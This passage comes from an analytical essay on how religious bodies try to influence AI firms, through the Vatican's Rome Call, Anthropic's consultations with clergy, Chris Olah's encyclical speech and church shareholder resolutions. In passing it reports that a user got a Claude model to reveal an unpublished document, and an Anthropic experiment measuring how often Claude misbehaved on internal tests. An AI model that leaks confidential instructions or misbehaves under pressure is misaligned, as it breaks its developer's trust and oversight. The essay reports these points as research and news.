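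Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of whether signers keep to the Rome Call. In May 2026 the Academy's new president, Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, said that the pledge "finds very strong confirmation today", according to the Rome Call for AI Ethics website. He meant that its ideas were relevant, and he gave no evidence about the companies. On the public record, signing led Microsoft and IBM to praise and publicise the Vatican's principles, which was a fairly small change in what they said because both were already talking about AI ethics.

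### How researchers scored another pledge

An evaluation would not be hard to do, because researchers have already carried one out on a different pledge. In 2023 President Biden's White House obtained eight voluntary commitments on AI from fifteen companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen:

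1. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find security flaws. They took the wording from the commitments themselves.
2. They collected what each company had published about its own conduct up to 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports.
3. Two of the researchers separately gave each company a 1 or a 0 on every indicator, with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

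The average score was 52 per cent in the first version of the paper and 54 per cent in the version Wang and colleagues published. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft shared the top score of 83 per cent, and Apple came last with 13 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a trained model. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on this.

A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, since the commitments mostly did not require it to publish anything, and a company can have good reason to keep its security measures secret. High scores can mislead too. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound although they made no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child safety organisations, even though its encryption prevents anyone from detecting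 sexual exploitation on its platform.

These scores also allow a rough comparison between companies that had signed the Rome Call by 2024 and companies that had not. Microsoft and IBM had signed, and both did well for companies of their kind. Microsoft tied for first place, and IBM, with 53 per cent, did best of the nine companies outside the Frontier Model Forum whose scores the paper lists. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which had not signed, matched Microsoft, and Google, which had not signed either, was only one indicator behind. Two companies are too few to show a pattern, and many of the indicators, such as those on stolen models, have little to do with the Rome Call.

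One indicator is close to the Rome Call's education area. The White House asked companies to support initiatives that help citizens understand what AI can do, what its limits are and how it affects them. None of the sixteen companies earned the point for this. Two of them, Microsoft and IBM, had signed the Rome Call nearly five years earlier, pledging to raise public awareness of AI.

### Scoring the Rome Call

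The same method would work for the Rome Call if someone first turned its principles into questions with definite answers. A first attempt might look like this:

| Part of the Rome Call | Question | Where to find the answer |
|---|---|---|
| People should know when they are dealing with a machine | Does the company's chatbot always admit to being AI when a user asks? | Tests of the product |
| Transparency | Must business customers give people reasons for automated decisions about them? | Terms of service |
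| Responsibility | Does the company name a person or board that answers for each model? | Company documents |
| Impartiality | Does it publish error rates by sex, race and language before a release? | Technical reports |
| Reliability | Does it publish how often the model gives false answers? | Technical reports |
| Security and privacy | Can users stop the company from training on their conversations? | Account settings |
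| Education | Does it pay for public teaching about the limits of AI? | Company accounts and course materials |

These questions are deliberately easy, and a company could pass most of them while building something the pope would condemn. IBM would probably pass the one on responsibility because it has an ethics board. A harder question would be whether the board had ever stopped a sale.

To tell whether the pledge made a difference, researchers would also need to score companies before and after they signed, and compare the change with any change at similar companies that never signed. The White House study does not allow this comparison because it scored only signatories, and only once. Salesforce would be a good subject, since it signed recently and its older policies should be easy to find.

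The foundation could commission such a study itself or ask a university that has signed. Wang and colleagues suggest a simpler approach, in which companies publish a report six months after making a promise, saying what they did and whether they would have done it anyway. The foundation already requires signers to report, so it would only need to set a deadline and publish the reports.

### Cover for business as usual, or a language for later laws

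Critics think pledges do harm because signing one makes a company look responsible, and politicians may then feel less need to regulate it. Some of this suspicion comes from within the Vatican. In May 2026 Bishop Antonio Staglianò, president of the Pontifical Academy of Theology, said that if the Church organised a code of ethics, technology giants "would manipulate it, bypass it and exploit it as they please", according to the USCCB's *Pope will show an ethical code for AI is not enough*. He wanted a change of heart and a political and social revolution instead.

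The companies' preferences give the critics some support. *Pope Leo Warns Of Risks of AI*, a repost of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that some technology executives want to avoid the binding international treaty the Vatican has pushed for, and that a number of companies prefer voluntary guidelines. Kahn notes that Microsoft and IBM also belonged to the Partnership on AI, which critics had accused of using its influence to weaken regulation.

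However, the Rome Call is a poor tool for avoiding regulation, because its text calls for new regulation. A campaigner could quote that line to Microsoft's lobbyists. Critics would have good evidence if a signer had used the pledge to argue that a law was unnecessary, but no such case is known.

When he launched the pledge, Paglia defended it by saying that signing would affect companies' costs and that the Rome Call contributed to a "common language", according to the RenAIssance Foundation's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022). Neither Microsoft nor IBM has yet shown an effect on its costs. The claim about a common language is more promising, because a legislature that wants to regulate a new technology needs terms that companies, engineers and officials already understand, and a voluntary text can supply them. People interviewed for Transformer's *AI companies are falling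 short on their promises to the White House* similarly said that the White House commitments let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a good test of whether this happened. Its preamble draws on voluntary ethical principles, including transparency, non-discrimination and privacy, but it takes them from guidelines that an EU expert group published in 2019, a year before the Rome Call, and it does not mention the Rome Call. Voluntary principles can evidently enter law, though these were not the Vatican's. Kahn reported that governments, companies and other groups had been issuing such principles for three years by the time Microsoft and IBM signed in Rome, so a later law that uses words like "transparency" could have taken them from many other sources.

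The word "algorethics" would be much easier to trace. It has spread among religious organisations, and Religions for Peace's *AI Thematic Dialogue summary* (2026) sets out the six principles under a version of it. But Religions for Peace is hardly independent of the Vatican's campaign, since its Japanese branch helped organise the Hiroshima event. The White House commitments, which Microsoft and IBM accepted, do not use the word.

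The Vatican addressed labelling after the White House did. The Hiroshima Addendum called in July 2024 for a reliable way to trace the origin of digital images, video and audio. Microsoft had promised the White House in July 2023 to work on this, and IBM made the same promise that September.

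## Advising AI developers in private and in public

The Rome Call asks companies to endorse principles that a Vatican academy launched. Religious advisers can also work on companies' own documents, including those that set out how a model should behave. Anthropic has said the most about using such advisers, although it kept many of the meetings confidential. Advice can reach engineers while a model is still being built, but outsiders can rarely tell whether anyone took it.

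### The Minerva Dialogues

The Minerva Dialogues are annual closed-door meetings between the Vatican and people from Silicon Valley. According to News Public Trust, they began with a conversation in a Dominican library in Rome and are named after the church next door, Santa Maria sopra Minerva. The Silicon Valley executives were curious about religious traditions in general, but the Catholic Church had a headquarters they could approach.

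The Vatican's Dicastery for Culture and Education now promotes the meetings. Exaudi's *Dialogue is a road to peace-building* reproduces an address in which Pope Francis welcomed scientists, engineers, business leaders, lawyers and philosophers alongside Church officials. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and senior Microsoft executive Kevin Scott have attended.

Much of the contact is less formal. Crux's *Silicon Valley priest says Big Tech is open to Vatican on AI* (2026) quotes Brendan McGuire, a parish priest in Los Altos, California, who used to work in the technology industry. He said one-to-one talks with several companies had been going on for seven to nine years, and that executives from across the industry had come to the Vatican, "all behind the scenes".

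Private meetings let executives admit doubts that would alarm shareholders and let bishops ask basic questions without embarrassment. But without minutes, outsiders cannot compare what Church officials asked for with what Google or Microsoft later did, so the Minerva Dialogues have not been shown to have influenced any company. They may have helped a few clergy gain the industry's trust. Bishop Paul Tighe, an official of the dicastery, attended Minerva talks in California for several years, and he and McGuire later advised Anthropic.

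### What Anthropic said it wanted

By May 2026 Anthropic had held discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. In a 19 May post, *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026), the company said it hoped the talks would inform the values it trains into its model Claude, the behaviours it tests for, and Claude's constitution, a long document describing the character it wants Claude to have.

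The first talks were about moral formation, or how someone develops a good character that holds up under pressure. Anthropic said it did not want to align Claude with any one tradition. It also wanted to tell its guests what it knew about frontier AI and what it thought people should do about the risks, so it meant to persuade as well as listen.

Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher of religion at the University of Notre Dame and one of the guests, describes a meeting in ABC News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (2026), an Associated Press report. Staff explained the models in plain terms, and the religious leaders then responded. Topics ranged from whether humans have souls to whether third graders should use a chatbot to learn to read. Sullivan found the company's engagement with religion more rigorous than that of other technology companies.

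Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, told Scientific American that Anthropic's staff "realized that they needed help". A participant quoted in beSpacific's *Anthropic Asks Christian Leaders for Help Steering Claude's Spiritual Development* said that some staff did not want to rule out that they were creating a being to whom they owed a moral duty, while others found that way of thinking unhelpful. Ramesh (2026), in *Anthropic consults Hindu monk to discuss AI ethics*, reports that the company also consulted a Hindu monk.

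### Looking for the advice in Claude

The constitution is the most obvious place to look for any effect of religious advice on Claude. Anthropic published it on 21 January 2026, after a user had got a Claude model to reveal an earlier version. Willison (2026) noticed in *Claude's new constitution* that two of the fifteen outside reviewers named at the end of the constitution, McGuire and Tighe, were Catholic clergy. Green also reviewed it, according to an Observer profile that Currier quotes.

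The acknowledgement gives three Catholics a prominent place, but it shows only that they helped to review the text, not that they influenced any particular passage. A researcher could compare the extracted version with the published one and ask the reviewers which changes they had requested, though any who signed confidentiality agreements may not be free to answer.

The reviewers and the pope seem to have had little effect on Anthropic's position on AI wellbeing. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic writes that it does not know whether Claude has any wellbeing. It apologises for any harm it is needlessly causing Claude, in case Claude has interests that matter morally. It also promises to interview models when it retires them and, except in extreme cases, to keep the files that store its released models for as long as the company exists. Four months later, Pope Leo denied outright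 that AI systems have experiences. The Catholic reviewers may have been less certain than he was, or may not have raised the matter, or Anthropic may have heard their objections and kept the passage.

A clearer trace of outside advice comes from an experiment that Anthropic described in its May post. In one session, scholars kept returning to the role of a mentor, someone a person can turn to when pushed to act against their own values. Anthropic's researchers tried to imitate this:

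1. They gave Claude a tool that it could use in the middle of a task.
2. When Claude used the tool, it received a short reminder of its own ethical commitments.
3. The researchers then measured how often Claude misbehaved on several internal tests.

Claude tended to use the tool just before consequential actions, and it misbehaved much less often when the researchers built the tool into its decision-making. They did not yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from the pause. They could find out by testing a tool that makes Claude pause but returns neutral text instead of a reminder.

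The experiment is good evidence that a consultation changed what Anthropic's researchers tried. It is weaker evidence of religious influence, because Anthropic described the scholars in that session as working on neuroscience and character formation and did not say that any of them represented a religion. Anthropic also did not say that it had put the tool into a model it released.

The evidence for the other large developers mainly shows contact with religious institutions. OpenAI joined Anthropic at the Faith-AI Covenant roundtable. According to the Associated Press, representatives of Meta, Google and Amazon have met with the Vatican, and Microsoft has pursued religious outreach vigorously. These contacts are weaker evidence than the names at the end of Claude's constitution, because none of them links a religious adviser to a rule that ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot follows, or to a decision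 to delay or withdraw a model.

### Olah's speech and the industry's reactions

The Vatican invited Anthropic to help present *Magnifica Humanitas* on 25 May, and Chris Olah, who leads the company's research into the internal workings of its models, accepted. A senior Vatican source told National Catholic Reporter that the Vatican did not usually invite outsiders, and that the invitation showed how much it wanted to take part in discussions about AI.

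In his speech, which Anthropic (2026) published, Olah said that every frontier lab, including his own, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. He named the need to make money, the race to stay at the frontier, geopolitics, pride and ambition. He therefore asked for informed critics outside the industry who would tell the labs when they were failing. He also put three questions to the Church:

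- How can poor countries share in the gains if AI replaces human labour on a very large scale?
- What would it take for people and families to flourish alongside AI?
- What are AI models, given that researchers keep finding things inside them that they cannot explain?

Olah's speech changed Anthropic's rhetoric at most, because he promised no change in what the company does. But campaigners for independent oversight can now quote a founder who says good intentions are not enough. Wagman (2026) did so five days after the speech in *Pope and Anthropic agree AI companies cannot govern alone*, pairing Olah's admission with a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI leaders, including himself, should not be the ones deciding the technology's future.

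Others in the industry were hostile. Peters (2026) reported in October, in *Bei KI wird der Papst zum "Antichristen"* ("On AI, the Pope Becomes the 'Antichrist'"), that the prominent investor Peter Thiel had attacked the pope. The attack suggests that Leo's views had become hard to ignore, but it isn't evidence that they changed anyone's plans.

The invitation also drew complaints that the Vatican was tacitly endorsing a giant technology company (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Tangermann, in *Eating and Having Cake*, saw a double standard in Anthropic's appearance beside a pope who wanted to disarm AI.

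### The dispute over paragraph 99

Olah had nearly stayed away. Elizabeth Dias, the religion correspondent of The New York Times, reported the story on 29 September. Hale (2026) summarizes it in detail in *NYT*, a commentary sympathetic to the pope.

Since autumn 2025, Anthropic had been holding private meetings and calls with religious scholars, many of them under nondisclosure agreements. According to the Times, the company wanted to raise the possibility that Claude is conscious or has moral status, meaning that its interests count for their own sake. One evening in April, an executive took a group of religious thinkers to an expensive restaurant in San Francisco. The guests went home with a handwritten note, a mug and a bound copy of Claude's constitution.

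The Vatican had first invited Amodei to the launch, and Olah went after Amodei declined. Days before the event, Olah received an advance copy of the encyclical. In paragraph 99, Leo writes that AI systems "do not undergo experiences", have no body, feel neither joy nor pain and lack a moral conscience. Olah was so alarmed that he "proposed pulling Anthropic out of the event", according to the Times, as quoted in Catholic Culture's *Anthropic cofounder made case to Vatican that AI could be conscious*. The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026) reports that he went in the end because he felt a responsibility to voice his concerns.

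Two participants told the Times that Olah and his team privately lobbied the pope's advisers at the Vatican to take the possibility of machine consciousness seriously. Anthropic declined to discuss the matter (Landymore, 2026, *Anthropic Has Been Aggressively Lobbying the Vatican to Consider AI Consciousness*).

Olah probably lobbied to influence what the Vatican would say next. Hale presents the lobbying as an attempt to edit papal teaching, but that is unlikely because Leo had signed the encyclical on 15 May, before Olah travelled to Rome. Olah also raised the disagreement gently in public, telling the audience that his team had found internal states in its models that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease".

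This statement does not strictly contradict paragraph 99. A state functions like fear if it has the effects that fear has in a person, such as making the model more cautious after a threat. Whether the model feels anything is a separate question, and Olah said he did not know what his findings meant. Leo firmly answered that it does not. His answer rests on a view of what persons are. Research on a model's internal states can challenge that view but probably cannot settle whether it is right.

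The disagreement matters for policy because, if models might have interests of their own, a government could have reason to restrict how companies train, copy or delete them, and perhaps to give them some legal protection. Leo had not changed his position by October, five months after the lobbying, when he spoke against legal status for machines.

The episode shows that companies also use these meetings to influence religious bodies. In 1983 a British official used a friendly briefing to steer the Catholic bishops away from the peace movement. Anthropic was more open about its intentions, having said publicly that it would share its own views. But its May post did not mention consciousness, which the Times described as the campaign's purpose.

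### The refusal of some military uses

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the strongest evidence of an AI developer changing its conduct at a cost. The company put business with a very large customer at risk by refusing to allow some military uses of Claude, and the dispute went to court. Microsoft and IBM took no such risk when they signed the Rome Call.

Religious advice preceded the dispute. McGuire, Tighe and Green had reviewed the constitution before Anthropic published it in January 2026, and the Vatican had repeated its call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons a year earlier. But the constitution describes how Claude should behave, while the dispute was about what a customer could do with Claude. Secular campaigners had also long asked for limits on autonomous weapons, so the match with the Vatican's demand is weak evidence of religious influence.

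Anthropic's stated reasons are evidence against religious influence. The company rules out fully autonomous weapons because it considers them too unreliable, a technical objection that would no longer apply if the systems improved. Leo objects to letting any machine make life-or-death decisions, however reliable it is. If Anthropic had taken its position from the Church, it would probably have given a reason closer to his.

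Contact with the Vatican also did not produce the same restraint at Google and Amazon. Both companies reportedly suspended their terms of service for the Israeli government.

Religious support after the refusal is easier to show. Green and other Catholic scholars filed a court brief backing Anthropic against the Pentagon, according to the Observer profile quoted by Currier. Such a brief can show judges that a serious moral tradition supports a company's refusal. It may also help the company hold its position by showing staff and customers that others regard the refusal as a matter of principle. But the scholars filed their brief after Anthropic had already refused, so it cannot have caused the refusal.

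### Whether religion can supply rules for a model

Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, doubts that companies can get what they are looking for. He told the Associated Press that people commonly treat religion as a rule book from which anyone can extract moral principles. This approach suits religions built around scripture, in practice mostly Judaism, Christianity and Islam, but distorts traditions whose followers do not see them mainly as systems of ethics. It also leaves out the ritual, doctrine and relationships through which believers live.

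Anthropic could answer that it asked how character forms, which is a better question than which rules to copy. The reminder tool experiment came from an idea about relationships, but it also illustrates Keane's point, because the mentor became software that returns a paragraph of text. The Catholic Herald reports that Olah was also interested in how imitating the sacrament of confession might affect a model's self-understanding. For Catholics, confession involves a priest, a penitent who is sorry, and God's forgiveness. An imitation could keep the practice of admitting faults, which might well be useful, but it would not be the sacrament.

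Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral views. This would at least avoid letting one company's founders decide for everyone, but averages work badly when people disagree about what is forbidden. For example, the World Council of Churches wants armed forces to stop using AI to choose targets, while many governments want to use it that way. A model that helped with half the targets would satisfy neither side. Someone must also choose the weights, and counting every person equally would give small religions almost no say.

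Anthropic's alternative is for Claude to draw on the full range of religious, secular and political views. This works fairly well when a user asks what different traditions teach about war. It helps less when Claude must either carry out a task or refuse, because either response means the developer has chosen between the traditions, even if it consulted all of them.

### Who gives the advisers a right to be heard

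Olah said it is a mistake to think AI is best left to computer scientists like him. He argued that computer science explains how to give a model a character, but that choosing the character is also a matter for religion, philosophy and society at large. This was his answer to critics who would say that clergy should not advise on a technology they do not understand.

This reply is good on values but weaker for paragraph 99, where Leo makes a claim about what AI systems are like inside. Scientists and philosophers who study consciousness have as much reason to be heard on that as a pope. There is ignorance on the AI side too. Hale recalls meeting a key contact between an AI lab and Catholics who did not know what an encyclical was.

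Even competence would not give the advisers a mandate. Nobody elected McGuire or Tighe to speak for Claude's users, most of whom are not Catholic. Nobody elected the philosophers on the list or Anthropic's founders either, so the lack of a mandate is a reason to consult more widely, not to exclude clergy. Leo's criticism of the industry also applies here. The Decoder's *At the launch of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical* quotes him saying that a more moral AI is not enough "if that morality is determined by a few". Adding fifteen reviewers slightly enlarges that group, but the company still decides.

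### Whether private advisers can stay independent

Advisers who value their access may become reluctant to criticise the company that grants it. In a post that Hale quotes, the theologian David Decosimo complained that Anthropic had courted religious leaders under nondisclosure agreements while "wining & dining them to the max". McGuire's congregation includes AI researchers, and Green reviewed Anthropic's document before supporting the company in court.

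Technology companies have spent money to win goodwill at the Vatican before. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, Salesforce and Google supported a 2018 programming contest there, which a network led by the priest Éric Salobir helped to organise.

None of this proves that anyone softened their advice in return. Green may have backed Anthropic because he thought it was right, and Leo left paragraph 99 unchanged. But the pope is in an unusually strong position because he does not need another invitation from an AI company. A scholar whose work depends on access to the company's staff might need one.

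A company may have good reason to keep unreleased research confidential, but if the confidentiality agreement also covers the advice, an adviser can't reveal that the company ignored it. Before agreeing to take part, religious advisers could ask for the right to publish their recommendations. Anthropic could then reply to each one, as the American bishops' critics could respond to successive drafts of *The Challenge of Peace*.

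## Using shareholder votes

Religious advisers need an invitation from an AI company, but shareholders can question its board without one. Some Catholic orders, Protestant denominations and church pension funds own shares in technology companies and use them to raise moral objections. No religious body is known to have won a vote on AI at a company that builds frontier models, though investors have obtained some promises from companies that use AI.

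### From a private meeting to a vote

In the United States the process usually has four steps:

1. A religious order or fund that owns shares asks the company for talks.
2. If the talks stall, it files a resolution, a short written request to the board, for the next annual meeting.
3. The company may offer a commitment. If the investors are satisfied, they withdraw the resolution.
4. If not, the shareholders vote.

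The vote is only advisory. Sister Susan Francois of the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace told Global Sisters Report (2026) that a board could ignore a resolution even if every shareholder supported it.

The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR), a coalition of religious and other investors, coordinates much of this work. ICCR's *Catalyzing Corporate Change* (2026) reports that its members filed 436 resolutions for 2026. Shareholders voted on 256 of them, and members withdrew 58 in return for commitments. These totals are a poor measure of religious influence, because one member that specialises in corporate governance filed most of the 255 governance resolutions.

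Companies left another 97 resolutions off the ballot. Until November 2025, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, gave an opinion on whether a company could exclude a resolution. They have stopped, and companies now decide for themselves. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve resolutions filed by all kinds of investors, and four still reached the ballot. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Amazon also excluded a resolution from the American Baptist Home Mission Societies that year.

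### The South African precedent

In 1971, the Episcopal Church filed the first shareholder resolution by a religious organisation, asking General Motors to leave South Africa because of apartheid. The SEC had not usually allowed resolutions on non-financial subjects. Paul Neuhauser, a law professor and Episcopalian, persuaded it to allow this one, according to The Living Church's *Neuhauser Honored for Half-Century of Responsible Investing*. Presiding Bishop John Hines, the head of the Church, told the shareholders' meeting that the company was strengthening a "racist dictatorship", in a speech quoted by the Episcopal Church Archives. The resolution won about 3 per cent of the vote, according to Pension Boards-UCC, a Protestant pension fund. ICCR traces its origin to this campaign.

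General Motors did not announce its departure until 1986, by which time it was losing money in South Africa and Congress had imposed sanctions. In a 1999 study of the wider campaign, the economists Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan found that shareholder pressure and divestment had little visible effect on the share prices of companies with South African business, or on South Africa's own markets. This is good evidence that investors did not hurt these companies by selling their shares. The study did not test whether fifteen years of church resolutions helped make apartheid an issue in Congress, which may have been their more important effect.

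### Facial recognition at Amazon

In January 2019, a group of investors including the Sisters of St. Joseph of Brentwood asked Amazon to stop selling facial recognition software to government agencies until its board determined that the technology did not threaten civil rights, according to Fortune's *Activist Shareholders Push Amazon to Stop Selling Facial Recognition Software* (2019). Cawley reported in *Amazon Defeats Facial Recognition Critics* (2019) that the resolution won 2.4 per cent of the vote.

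Harrington Investments, a secular firm, filed a milder resolution for the same meeting, asking only for a study of the risks. It won 28 per cent of the vote, according to *In Strong Showing for First-of-its-Kind Shareholder Proposal, 37% of Independent Shareholders Vote*, published by Open MIC, the non-profit that organised both resolutions. Many investors were evidently willing to ask Amazon for information but not to tell it to give up a product.

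According to PRI, a network of investors, support for a study rose to 31.9 per cent in 2020, shortly before Amazon paused police use of the software. Support reached 40.7 per cent in a later year, according to PRI's *Rekognition*. Amazon's managers still opposed the study, and it never won a majority.

### AI resolutions since 2024

In 2024 a campaign by Open MIC, Arjuna Capital and Ekō, none of them a religious body, asked companies to report on the risks of misinformation from generative AI. Its resolution won 16.7 per cent of the vote at Meta. Glass Lewis calculated that average support for AI resolutions at Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4 per cent in 2024 to 9.8 per cent in 2025 and 7.6 per cent in 2026. Part of the fall may reflect a different mix of requests, since investors filed more AI resolutions in 2026, on more varied subjects.

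The table shows the main resolutions with a religious filer.

| Company and year | Religious filer | Request | Vote | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2025 | Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary | Report on whether its checks stop customers from using its AI and cloud services to violate human rights | 26.3% | Restricted some Israeli military use before the vote |
| Alphabet, 2026 | United Church of Canada's pension plan | Make AI oversight a formal duty of the board's audit committee | 3.7% | Refused, citing a new risk committee |
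| Meta, 2026 | Adrian Dominican Sisters' investment board, as co-filer | Explain how it will meet its climate targets while AI uses more energy | 6.9% | Nothing known |
| Palantir, 2026 | Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace | Publish an assessment of how its products affect human rights | 13% | Refused |

Most of these are requests for reports, much more modest than the same churches' requests to governments. The pension plan defended its Alphabet resolution on grounds of sound governance and material risks in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Religious investors have good reason to argue this way because they need votes from funds that care about returns. But a fund's vote for such a report doesn't mean that it endorses the pope's views on AI.

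The Microsoft result is the most impressive of the four. The Catholic order led 59 shareholders with just over $80 million in shares, a tiny part of the company, and their proposal won more than a quarter of the votes. *Microsoft shareholders reject Gaza-related human rights review proposal* (Combs, 2025) reports that the filers cited allegations about the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's technology. JLens, an investment adviser affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights group, opposed the resolution because it considered it part of a campaign to boycott Israel (ADL, 2025). The request covered any customer, though the filers' main evidence concerned only one. IPJC, a Catholic justice centre, has published a resolution making the same request for 2026 (IPJC, 2026).

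### How a resolution can win most outside votes and still fail

Each Microsoft share has one vote. At Alphabet, the founders and other insiders hold Class B shares, which have ten votes each, while investors on the stock market can buy shares with one vote or none. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control 52.7 per cent of the votes, so they can defeat any resolution even if every other shareholder supports it.

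In 2026 Mercy Investment Services, which invests for the Sisters of Mercy, and the firm NorthStar asked Alphabet to give every share one vote. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) provides the figures needed to work out how outside shareholders voted:

1. Shareholders cast 12,370 million votes, including abstentions, and 3,847 million were in favour. The official result was therefore 3,847 ÷ 12,370, or 31.1 per cent.
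2. Class B shares carried 8,358 million votes. Alphabet does not publish results by class, so assume that insiders cast all of these against the resolution.
3. That leaves 12,370 − 8,358, or 4,012 million votes from everyone else.
4. Outside support was 3,847 ÷ 4,012, or about 96 per cent.

The resolution lost by more than two to one, although nearly all the outside votes were in favour. *Insider Shares at Tech Companies Present Governance Risk to Investors* (Minette, 2026) reports that a similar resolution at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, won about 85 per cent of outside votes but only 26.5 per cent of all votes.

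By the same calculation, the resolutions on AI had much weaker support. The resolution from the United Church of Canada's pension plan won 461 million votes at Alphabet, or 11.5 per cent of the outside total, and the Meta climate resolution won about 22 per cent of outside votes. Both would have lost even if every share, including the founders', had one vote, because most other investors also disagreed with the request or preferred to leave the matter to the board.

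Founder control makes it harder to resubmit a resolution. SEC rules let a company exclude a resolution for a time if an earlier version won less than 5 per cent of the vote, including the founders' votes. The pension plan's resolution won 3.7 per cent, below that threshold, although its share of the outside vote was well above it.

### The disputed majority at Palantir

Palantir sells data analysis and AI software to governments, including the American immigration enforcement agency. Its products show how states use AI, though it is not a frontier developer. Palantir's board told shareholders that the assessment the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace wanted would provide no "materially useful information".

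The sisters' partner organisation, Investor Advocates for Social Justice, was almost certainly wrong when it announced that 56 per cent of non-insider shareholders had supported them in the June 2026 vote. It published the figure in *Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace Urge Palantir to Conduct Human Rights* (2026), and Global Sisters Report repeated it.

Palantir's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document it sends shareholders before the meeting, explains that a special class of shares raises the three founders' combined vote to just under half of the votes present. If the founders voted against the sisters, the 13 per cent support came entirely from the other shareholders, and roughly a quarter of their votes backed the sisters.

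The mistake seems to come from the table Investor Advocates for Social Justice used to count insider shares, which includes shares that insiders could get by exercising stock options but did not yet own. The table lists 157 million Class B shares for directors and executives, but only 100 million existed. Subtracting votes that nobody could have cast made the pool of outside votes look much too small, and the sisters' share of it much too large.

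A quarter of the outside vote is still respectable, and the sisters' supporters included Norway's central bank, which manages the country's oil fund, and the California public employees' pension fund. Francois said the result showed that investors agreed with Pope Leo, but large investors had their own reasons for concern. In February, for example, the New York City Comptroller, who oversees the city's pension funds, asked Palantir for a similar assessment and cited risks to shareholder value.

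### Developers that shareholders cannot reach

Investors must own shares in a company to file a shareholder resolution. OpenAI and Anthropic had not listed their shares on a stock exchange when religious investors filed their resolutions for 2026, so the nuns who could question Microsoft could not question either of them at an annual meeting. They could still ask Microsoft about OpenAI, in which it owns a large stake.

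Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, but Fortune reported that month that public shareholders would have almost no control. A trust whose members may not directly hold company stock elects most of the board. On nearly everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1 per cent of the vote through a single share held by their company. A religious order could buy stock and perhaps get its question onto the ballot, but it could not win without the founders' support. It would face a similar problem at SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI business. Minette reports that Musk has 80 per cent of SpaceX's voting rights.

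Religious investors should take seriously one defence of these arrangements, which is that a founder who can ignore shareholders can also ignore demands to put profit before safety. The resolutions on AI have mostly won only a small share of the vote, so there is little reason to expect that giving ordinary investors control would make developers more cautious.

### Whether losing votes change policy

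Katie McCloskey of Mercy Investment Services told Global Sisters Report that boards pay attention to shareholder votes even when support is low, and that she had often seen them act on resolutions that never won a majority. Francois added that nobody can know what would have happened if investors had not raised these questions. That is true, but it is not evidence that the questions made a difference.

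Microsoft is the best case for the claim. The sisters and their co-filers submitted their resolution on 1 July 2025, and on 25 September The Guardian reported that Microsoft had restricted the Israeli military's use of some of its technology. The filing could have contributed to the restriction, but the vote could not, because shareholders didn't vote until 5 December. The change also passes the test of cost, because Microsoft gave up some business.

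The match between the request and the outcome is weaker here, because the filers wanted a public report on Microsoft's checks and did not get one. The record also favours another explanation for the restriction. The campaign's own appeal to shareholders, *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem*, attributes it to journalists' revelations about mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft employees had also protested on its campus in August. A company that faced the same revelations but no shareholder resolution would be a useful comparison, but there is no obvious candidate. The investors may have added to the pressure, but the evidence does not show that they influenced the decision.

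The other cases are even weaker. Amazon paused police use of facial recognition after two years of resolutions, but IBM and Microsoft made similar announcements the same week, amid the protests over George Floyd's murder. Alphabet created its risk committee in October 2025, eight months before shareholders voted on AI oversight, and cited the committee as a reason to reject the pension plan's request. The plan can hardly take credit for the committee unless it had already raised the matter in private.

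Withdrawn resolutions provide much better evidence of influence, because the company makes a specific promise to the investors who asked for it. In 2026 CVS Health, an American healthcare company, agreed to disclose more about its use of AI and to take steps to ensure that its board has enough AI expertise. Equifax, which sells data about consumers to lenders and landlords, agreed to report on the risks of its AI, including its effects on people. ICCR lists both commitments, and they pass the tests of timing, match and record, although ICCR has an interest in the result and the companies gave up little. A non-profit and a family foundation led these negotiations, so a church can claim at most a share of the credit through the coalition.

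The same list includes a promise close to what the Catholic sisters wanted from Microsoft. Eaton, a manufacturer that increasingly relies on defence contracts, agreed with NorthStar, without a vote, to add language to its human rights policy about monitoring how customers use its defence systems. Microsoft's size and its contracts with many governments make it harder to persuade, but the sisters can cite Eaton's promise as a precedent in their next talks with Microsoft.

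## Pressing governments on AI

Because the founders of Alphabet and Meta can outvote any shareholder but have to obey the law, religious bodies have also taken their demands about AI to legislatures, summits and treaty conferences. Officials have often welcomed these groups warmly but kept to their existing plans. The main exception is a US Senate vote in July 2025, in which religious groups were on the winning side.

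### The ban on state AI laws

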